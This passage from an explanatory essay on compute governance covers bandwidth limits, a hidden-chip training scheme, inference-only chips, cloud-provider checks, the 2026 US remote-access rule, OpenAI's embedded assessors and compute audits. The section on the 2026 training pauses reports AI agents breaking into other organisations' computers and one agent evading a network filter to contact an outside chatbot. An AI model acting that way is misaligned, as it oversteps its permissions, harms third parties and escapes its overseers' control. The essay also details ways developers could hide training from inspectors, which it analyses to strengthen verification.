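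t = 16 × P ÷ B

For the model with 200 billion parameters, each exchange is 3.2 × 10¹² bits, or 400 gigabytes. Suppose the company divides its 10,000 chips into ten groups and trains on 15 million tokens per step. The 52-day run then has a million steps of about 4.5 seconds each, and each group needs a link of roughly 700 gigabits per second to finish one exchange per step. If inspectors limit the link to one gigabit per second, each exchange takes 53 minutes, and the exchanges alone take about 100 years.

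Inference across the same link would hardly slow down, because only questions and answers have to cross it. Even if each chip in a group of 1,000 produced 2,000 tokens a second, at four bytes per token, the answers would need only about 64 megabits per second.

The limit doesn't affect training within a group, so larger groups can complete larger runs despite it. A single group of 1,000 chips can finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days without using the outside link. With a group of 100, the same run would take 290 days, but some large models need more than 100 chips to serve many customers efficiently.

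Developers can also exchange gradients less often. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) let eight groups of chips train separately for hundreds of steps before combining their changes. The models were as good as those from ordinary synchronous training, with 500 times less communication. In the example, the company would need only 2,000 exchanges, which would take 74 days. Even if computing stopped during each exchange, the run would take about four months instead of a century.

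The experiment used models of at most 400 million parameters, so it doesn't prove that the method works as well for a model 500 times larger. Inspectors could also reduce the limit to 100 megabits per second, which would lengthen the exchanges to two years. But that would leave little bandwidth for the busiest inference services, especially if they handled images or video, and the company could recover some of the lost time by compressing the gradients.

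### Reinforcement learning across a slow link

Reinforcement learning causes a different problem because only the chips that update the weights need fast links to each other. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer updates the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is ordinary inference, and the attempts are mostly text, which a slow link can easily carry.

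Suppose that inspectors verify 95% of a company's computing, and the other 5% trains in secret. Of its 10,000 chips, 9,500 run inference that the company declares honestly, and 500 hidden chips update the weights. Whether 500 are enough depends on how the work divides. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on one takes about six, but chips often generate text inefficiently because they wait for memory. If generation runs at a tenth of the effective rate of training, and the company trains on one attempt in six, the ratio of chip time is:

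(6 × 2 ÷ 0.1) : 6 = 120 : 6 = 20 : 1

The weight updates would then need just under 5% of the chip time. In 100 days, the 500 hidden chips could do about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. The 9,500 declared chips would contribute another 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by generating attempts, making the whole run nearly three times as large as one on the hidden chips alone. If the verifier reran the declared work, it would find genuine inference with correct outputs.

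The slow link would be some obstacle, because the hidden chips have to send updated weights back to the others, and each 400-gigabyte transfer takes 53 minutes. But developers have found that the model generating the attempts can be slightly out of date. The company Prime Intellect demonstrated this in *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which trained a model with 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning. Computers around the world generated the attempts and received new weights over the internet.

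This makes bandwidth limits less effective at enforcing a pause, at least for reinforcement learning on an existing model. They remain useful against training a large model from scratch, which uses most of its computation to calculate gradients.

A verifier could close part of the gap by allowing the declared chips to load only approved weights. The company then couldn't send them its updated model. The chips would have to generate attempts with an older model, and these would become less useful as the hidden copy changed. The verifier could also use the hashes from compute accounting to detect a declared model whose weights changed every few hours. The company might explain such changes as routine improvement where the rules allow some training, but would struggle to do so during a complete pause.

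### Chips that can only run models

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. To enforce it, chip makers would stop producing chips that can train frontier models and produce inference-only chips instead. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-author of the working paper, told Nautilus that these chips would restrict certain operations needed for training. The chips could also be built to run only models that had passed a safety check, in which case the people who approve the models would control which ones the chips could run.

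Some chips are designed for inference, but Scher and Thiergart warn that owners could probably adapt some of them for training without much effort. They cite a blog post that describes doing so with Amazon's Inferentia chip. Other designs follow such a rigid order of operations that they may already be unsuitable for training. Scher and Thiergart consider it moderately feasible to manufacture chips that are deliberately bad at training, and expect this to take one to four years.

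Removing the circuits for the backward pass might not stop a chip from training models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023), Malladi and colleagues adjusted a model's weights by making small random changes and checking whether the results improved. The method needs many more steps than ordinary training, so it is a poor way to build a frontier model from scratch, but it can adapt an existing one. A chip that lets its owner load any weights could therefore still do some training.

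The strictest design stores the model's weights in the chip's circuits. Taalas, a Canadian company, has built a chip, the HC1, that permanently contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. Taalas claims that the chip produces about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, but aicentral noted in *Hardwired* that independent test results had not yet appeared. At the same density, a model with 200 billion parameters would need about 25 chips.

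The HC1 also has some rewritable memory for adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust the model's behaviour. Its owner could therefore still alter the model somewhat, using adapters trained on other chips. During a pause, this could help developers correct a fault in an approved model, but it might also let users weaken its safeguards. Regulators would have to decide whether adapters need approval too.

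AMD has agreed to buy Taalas, which makes model-specific AI chips. Analysts cited in Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* expected the chips to suit only stable, high-volume work, because customers have to replace the hardware to change the model. Taalas can switch models by altering two metal layers of the design, but only for chips that haven't left the factory. This would be less of a drawback during a pause. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint article by three of the paper's authors, points out that such chips become more attractive when new frontier models stop appearing.

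For the first years of a pause, most AI chips would still be able to train models. The plan is to register them, verify that they aren't being used for training, and phase them out as inference-only chips arrive. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician and co-author, told Nautilus that the verification tools are still in development. The replacement rates that Petrie and Aarne use don't apply under a pause. Chips usually fall out of frontier use when much more powerful ones arrive, but during a pause the old chips would remain the best available for training, so governments would have to remove or disable them.

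Until then, the 95% and 5% case remains possible, with inference-only chips generating the attempts and a few old chips updating the weights. Chips with one model fixed in their circuits would prevent this more reliably, because they can't load the updated weights.

Fithian argues that a violation that mattered would be too large to hide. He estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months, and points out that China has less AI hardware in total than OpenAI. This argument is strong at first but weakens as training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed to train a given model halved every year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would need about 100 after ten years. If it halved every two years, the run would need about 3,100. A pause might slow these efficiency gains by limiting experiments, and the authors say that the length of the pause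 depends partly on those gains.

Manufacturers would also have to keep building the limit into new chips. Very few companies can supply the equipment for making advanced chips. ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the circuits, and it relies on a single German firm for their mirrors. Governments could therefore control new production more easily than existing chips. The three authors acknowledge that governments would have to monitor chip production strictly, take a thorough census of existing chips and prevent the owners of approved models from exploiting a monopoly. They also suggest keeping some chips that can train models in internationally supervised research centres.

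Holliday thinks the hardest part may be political will. The paper considers a plan in which both the United States and China want to pause, provided each can check the other. If China refused, controls on equipment might slow it down, but inference-only chips in American data centres wouldn't limit what China trained.

### Checking a chip's location

Export rules depend on where chips are, and a chip can give evidence of this without satellite navigation, which often doesn't work inside a data centre. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so the chip can't be farther away than:

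distance ≤ 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur receives the reply after five milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres, so it could be in Singapore but not in China. This is only a maximum, because busy networks and indirect cables add delay. Even if the chip were in the next building, a reply that took 50 milliseconds would only place it within 5,000 kilometres, which shows very little about its location.

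The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply but can't make it seem nearer, unless someone extracts the chip's key and uses it to answer from another machine. The check therefore works best with landmarks close to each data centre. Recent chips that already hold signing keys could run it without new hardware. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers.

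Confirming a chip's location doesn't show what the chip is doing. The chip in Kuala Lumpur could be answering customers' questions, training a model above a compute cap or running jobs for a remote tenant in China. A location check can show that a company still has the chips it declared. This helps with the initial chip count, but compute accounting also requires evidence of how the chips were used.

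### The Chip Security Act and fears of remote shutdown

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill would give the US Department of Commerce 180 days after enactment to require location checks on exported advanced chips. Exporters would have to tell the department if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. The bill also called for a study of further security mechanisms, which might include stricter limits on use.

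The chip industry objects that the required mechanisms are untested and possibly unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who supports location checks, told Reuters that month that much of the technology was already built into Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's optional software supports his view that a basic check is feasible, but the check may not work against a smuggler, who can leave optional software uninstalled or disconnect the chip from the internet. A compulsory scheme would have to treat missing replies as suspicious, then send someone to look for the chip or stop it from working.

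Many customers worry that their chips could be shut down remotely. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and shutdown functions in its H20 chip. Days later, in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025), Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied that its chips had any such functions. He argued against adding them because hackers and hostile states could exploit them.

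This objection is much stronger against a shutdown command than against a location check. Someone who misused the check would learn roughly where a chip is, which could still help an enemy find military data centres. Someone who stole the key to a shutdown command could stop computers at hospitals and banks as well as at AI companies. An offline licence needs no remote command, but the regulator can still stop the chips, more slowly, by refusing to renew it.

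Requiring two states to sign each licence could create the same deadlock as requiring them to approve firmware updates jointly, but one side's refusal to sign would shut down the other's data centres. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* partly addresses this by including workloads whose permission cannot be revoked. The states could agree in advance that certain inference would always be allowed, and require both signatures only for large training runs. The chips would then have to distinguish reliably between the two, even when their owner was trying to disguise one as the other.

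## Cloud providers, auditors and embedded assessors as outside checks

Most proposed limits inside chips are still only designs, but some outsiders can already see part of what an AI company does. A cloud provider owns the machines its tenant uses and bills for every hour of use. Auditors and assessors are usually in a weaker position because they depend on the company's systems and staff for information.

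### What a provider can see

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose giving cloud providers part of the job of checking AI developers, much as airlines check passengers' identities and banks watch for money laundering. They drew partly on interviews with providers to work out what information is available:

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the tenant falsify it? |
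|---|---|---|
| Identity, such as names, payment details and internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing, such as the type and number of chips and the hours rented | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Yes | Only by changing the job, which probably slows it down |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Only by changing the job, which probably slows it down |
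| Code, data and training settings | No, by design | The provider can't normally check |

Billing records alone can settle some cases. Suppose a tenant rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days. Even at their peak 16-bit rate, the chips can't do more than:

1,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using 8-bit numbers would roughly double this, to about half the European threshold of 10²⁵. The provider can therefore tell a regulator, without looking at the tenant's code, that no run on those machines reached the threshold. This assurance covers only that provider's chips.

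For a tenant with 10,000 chips, the ceiling is ten times higher and no longer rules out a forbidden run, so the provider must find out what kind of work the chips did. Heim and colleagues expect that providers can identify large training runs by their steady chip use and light internet traffic, though disguised runs are harder to recognise.

Large customers often rent whole servers. In a "bare-metal" rental, the tenant runs all the software on the server and could falsify the chips' own usage readings. The provider still controls the network and can measure usage there.

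Because customer workloads are confidential, a cloud provider can't see some of the details that rules depend on. It can't tell whether a model was trained mainly on biological data, which triggered a much lower threshold under the revoked US order, or whether a job continues training a model from an earlier job. Confidential computing could eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing their code or data, but Heim and colleagues found that providers couldn't yet verify them without seeing both.

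When a provider finds a violation, it can stop the job, slow it down or close the account. The tenant can't override these actions, whereas a company that runs its own scheduler can raise the limit.

### When the provider has a stake in the tenant

This check works only if the provider is willing to lose a customer. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the 12.5 million chip-hours in the earlier training example would earn a provider $25 million. A provider that stops the run halfway gives up half of that and probably the tenant's next contract. If a provider gets most of its revenue from one tenant, reporting that tenant could put it out of business.

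Investment creates a similar conflict. Microsoft has close financial ties to OpenAI, as Amazon has to Anthropic. Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both gain from rapid progress. A provider with a stake in its customer still wants accurate invoices, but it has less reason to ask how its chips were used or to tell a regulator.

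When the developer owns the data centre, as Google does, there may be no commercial invoice. One department allocates chips to another, and the same management controls both sets of records. Heim and colleagues suggest that regulators would need whistleblower schemes, stricter reporting or direct inspections in these cases. They also suggest requiring providers to stay sufficiently independent of their customers, possibly as a condition of a licence to operate.

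Someone also has to check the provider. Heim and colleagues propose spot checks and a register of chip sales, so that a provider can't leave a cluster out of its reports. This works within one country, but foreign governments may see the provider as acting for its home state. In 2022, for example, the US government used surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts.

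### Splitting a run across providers

A tenant can try to stay below a threshold by using several providers. Banks know this tactic as "structuring", in which a customer breaks up a large payment so that no single part triggers a report. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, describe three versions for computing:

- In sequential splitting, the tenant trains for a while with one provider, saves the weights and continues with another.
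- In parallel splitting, it trains with several providers at once and regularly combines the results.
- In masking, it makes training look like other work, for example by adding fake internet traffic so that the job resembles inference.

They argue that regulators could probably detect all three if five assumptions hold. The first is that fewer than ten cloud providers can support frontier training. The next three are that those providers can measure each job's use of chips, memory and networks, know who their customers are, and share information about large jobs with each other or with a central body. The last is that the developer wants to finish within about 18 months, because a model that takes much longer will be out of date.

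The deadline matters because it forces the developer to use many chips at once. To complete 10²⁶ FLOP in 18 months, or 47 million seconds, it needs an average rate of:

10²⁶ ÷ (4.7 × 10⁷) ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

That is about 5,300 H100s at the effective rate used earlier. If the developer splits the run among nine providers in sequence, each supplies 5,300 chips for two months. If it splits the run in parallel, each supplies about 590 chips for the whole 18 months. A central body that receives all nine reports can add them up in either case. But to detect parallel splitting, it would need providers to report customers with only a few hundred chips. Providers would also need to report each customer's rate of computing as well as its total, as Heim and colleagues recommend.

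The small number of providers makes it harder to evade a limit by splitting a training run among them. If nine providers each allow a customer just under 10²⁵ FLOP, the customer can't reach 9 × 10²⁵ without exceeding the limit at one of them. Heim and colleagues point out that a new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much training compute as the last. A threshold just above today's models would therefore force the developer of the next generation to find more than ten providers. The small number of providers does much less to protect a strict cap, because a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP can stay under a 10²⁵ limit with only three.

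The fourth assumption is the furthest from being true. Seferis and Fist say providers so far share such information only partially, and that the main difficulty is political because the United States, the EU and China would have to coordinate. A developer could also rent through companies that seem unrelated, or do part of the run in its own data centre without reporting it.

The first assumption may weaken as training methods improve. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), companies have already trained several frontier models across multiple data centres, and a growing number of startups are working on training over the internet with no central operator. The experiments that Seferis and Fist reviewed, including DiLoCo, were far smaller than frontier training. But if the methods scale up, a developer could rent from dozens of small providers that regulators had not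 thought to cover.

The fifth assumption fits a reporting rule better than a pause. Seferis and Fist consider a delay of three years or more "effectively safe" because other developers will have moved ahead by then. During a worldwide pause nobody else moves ahead, so a secret run that takes three years could still produce the world's most capable model.

### The American rule on remote access

In November 2026, the US government began requiring private companies to check some cloud customers. Companies headquartered in China already needed a licence to buy advanced American chips, but they could rent the same chips in other countries. The Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) to close this gap. The bureau filed the rule for publication on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. As an "interim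 final rule", it applies while the bureau is still collecting comments.

The rule covers companies whose headquarters, or whose parent company's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides such a company with a significant volume of computing. If a data centre takes on such a customer later, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres already serving these customers have 90 days to get one.

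"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100, this gives:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800
12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The Vanguard USA (2026) reports a similar figure of about 750. Such a limit restricts how fast a customer can compute, but not how much it can compute in total. At the effective rate used earlier, 760 chips reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 38 days and 10²⁵ in just over a year.

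Companies carry out the checks themselves. The official text requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says exporters are also expected to keep records of the data centre's own customer checks. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets the rule more strictly, saying the law will presume the exporter knew of a prohibited use.

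This is a change from a January rule on licensed exports to China (Federal Register, 2026), which relied on the recipient of the chips to screen out unauthorised remote users. Under the November rule, a seller that accepts a data centre's word without evidence takes a legal risk itself.

One of the rule's exemptions depends on what a customer does with the chips, which ownership checks don't show. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, don't need a licence. Billing records won't show whether a Chinese retailer is using its 2,000 chips for recommendations or to train a language model, so a provider would need some other evidence.

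A company might also stay below the threshold by splitting its rentals, for example by renting 700 chips from each of ten unrelated providers. The threshold applies to one data centre or to "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data as a unified whole. The rule covers indirect access through intermediaries, but a provider can apply it only to the arrangements it discovers.

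The rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had previously advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its export regulations, because the provider doesn't send the customer any goods, software or technology. The bureau had also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it couldn't regulate such access without new legislation.

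### The training pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work after their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. These pauses tested self-enforcement, because developers that run their own training have no independent provider to stop them.

OpenAI announced in August that it had paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks. According to its September post *Path to Astra*, it also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

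OpenAI announced a broader pause in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any inference that let them use tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

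Each company chose what to stop, used its own staff and software to stop it, and decided when to start again. The public evidence is mainly the companies' own statements and press reports based on them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. But its report covered how the agents had behaved, not whether training stopped afterwards.

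There are reasons to believe the companies. Many employees would have noticed if training had continued, and the companies lost money by delaying their own models. But an outsider couldn't have confirmed the August pauses even with a power meter at each data centre, because the pauses covered only certain kinds of training and the chips could continue with other work. An outsider would have needed job records and a way to check their labels.

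Even a short pause can involve a large amount of computing. In two weeks, 10,000 chips can do 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half the European threshold.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would work inside the company with access like that of employees. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz, who covers the AI industry in his newsletter thezvi, has collected the terms that OpenAI and the assessors published:

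| Assessor | What it will examine | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date | Access to saved weights, test results and monitoring records from that run; a second, broader assessment is not yet agreed |
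| Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI models | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models; a follow-up of about eight weeks planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire, which studies how models work internally | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; some publication |

OpenAI says the assessors will receive some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on the assessment. These include source code, training data, saved versions of models and conversations with staff.

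Apollo's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from a report, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

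Critics say this falls well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the assessors can read the company's Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments.

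OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately while working with outsiders. Whatever the reason, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor. All three researchers see the November programme as a retreat from the promise.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the list. Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, described the access as deep and focused on the most important safety claims. Mowshowitz himself thinks the four organisations are credible and their work is worth doing.

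The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which researchers signed in September, had asked for more. It called for evaluators to have the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior employees doing comparable work, and to be able to talk privately with relevant staff. It also called for companies to have no other significant business with their evaluators. Goodfire's role may conflict with this last condition, since its work is partly a service to OpenAI's researchers.

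The published terms don't say whether any assessor may inspect scheduler records or OpenAI's total use of computing, which is an important omission for a rule on compute. Source code and saved weights can help an assessor check a run that OpenAI has declared, but they don't show that there were no other runs. METR is assigned to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, but without records of all the runs, it has to rely on OpenAI to say which one is the largest.

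### What the law lets outsiders demand

The EU has the strongest of the powers considered here. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and any further information it needs to judge whether a general-purpose model's provider is complying. It could ask for job records and cloud invoices, and it can fine a company that supplies false ones. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include source code. But that article covers access to the model and doesn't mention counting chips or attaching meters in a data centre.

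California relies more on disclosure. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and all covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. As signed, the law doesn't require an independent audit. It also doesn't cap how much computing developers can use, so an inspector would have no limit to enforce.

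The law also gives special whistleblower protections to employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. An administrator who notices that someone has altered the scheduler's records may not qualify, and might have to rely on California's general protection for workers who report legal violations. The EU's whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act and isn't restricted to safety staff.

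The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has broader aims but no legal force. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. OpenAI presents its embedded assessors as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. If a company limits its auditor to a few safety tests, the government can't use the accord to make the company open its compute records.

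### Liability, audits and whistleblowers within one country

There is a good case that self-enforcement can work within one country when strong laws support it. Companies write their own financial accounts, and investors mostly rely on them because auditors check samples, directors can go to prison for fraud, and banks and customers hold matching records. A compute rule could work similarly, with managers signing the company's report and being personally liable for it. The company would keep its own scheduler and would not need to rebuild its data centres.

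Secrets are also hard to keep in a large organisation. If 20 people know about a hidden run and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Telling only five people would reduce that chance to about 23%, but five people would struggle to build and run a frontier model. Rewarding whistleblowers would raise each person's chance of reporting, while dismissing people who talk to outsiders would lower it.

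Fines are a less certain deterrent. Under the AI Act, a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. If it thinks it has a 30% chance of being caught, the expected fine is at most €180 million, which could be less than it hopes to earn from a better model. Losing access to the European market or prison for managers would be a much more serious threat.

The main objection is that auditors see only what the operator's systems show them. Stronger penalties don't help an auditor find a job that the operator has deleted from the scheduler's records or never ran through the scheduler.

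Financial auditing has had the same problem. In June 2020, the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion on its balance sheet probably didn't exist. The *Financial Times* reported that its auditor, EY, had for several years relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of checking directly with the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money. This happened even though Germany had accounting laws, liability and professional auditors.

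Wirecard also shows that a better audit needs evidence from someone other than the company. For compute, this could come from chip sellers, cloud providers, electricity suppliers and the auditor's own instruments. A domestic regulator can legally demand most of it. With those sources, self-enforcement may be adequate against a company that has much to lose, particularly for large runs that need many chips and staff. A small run on a few hundred of the company's own chips could still escape detection.

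### What a compute audit would inspect

An audit of a compute cap or a pause would have to cover more than the declared runs:

| What the auditor inspects | Evidence to compare it with | What a mismatch could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| List of all chips owned or rented, including spares and those under repair | Sales records, cloud invoices and a physical count | Undeclared clusters |
| Scheduler's job records, limits, exemptions and log of changes | Hashes that the company deposited earlier | Altered records or jobs exempted from the cap |
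| Start-up and maintenance records for each server | Readings from the auditor's own power and network meters | Training outside the scheduler |
| Saved weights, code and data for a random sample of jobs | Reruns on machines that the auditor trusts | False labels, or one run split into several jobs |
| What administrators and researchers say | Private interviews and whistleblower reports | Instructions to hide or mislabel work |

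The auditor should read the scheduler's database directly, through a read-only account, and should choose the dates and samples itself. The audit also has to cover subsidiaries and partners, since a company could otherwise move a run to one of them.

An auditor can usefully start with cloud invoices, because the cloud provider also holds a copy. Suppose a developer accounts for every hour on its own 10,000 chips, but invoices show that it also rented five million chip-hours. At the usual effective rate, those hours could have added 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, and the developer's own scheduler would have no record of them. The auditor could find this without any new hardware, but only with the right to see the invoices and ask the provider whether they are complete.
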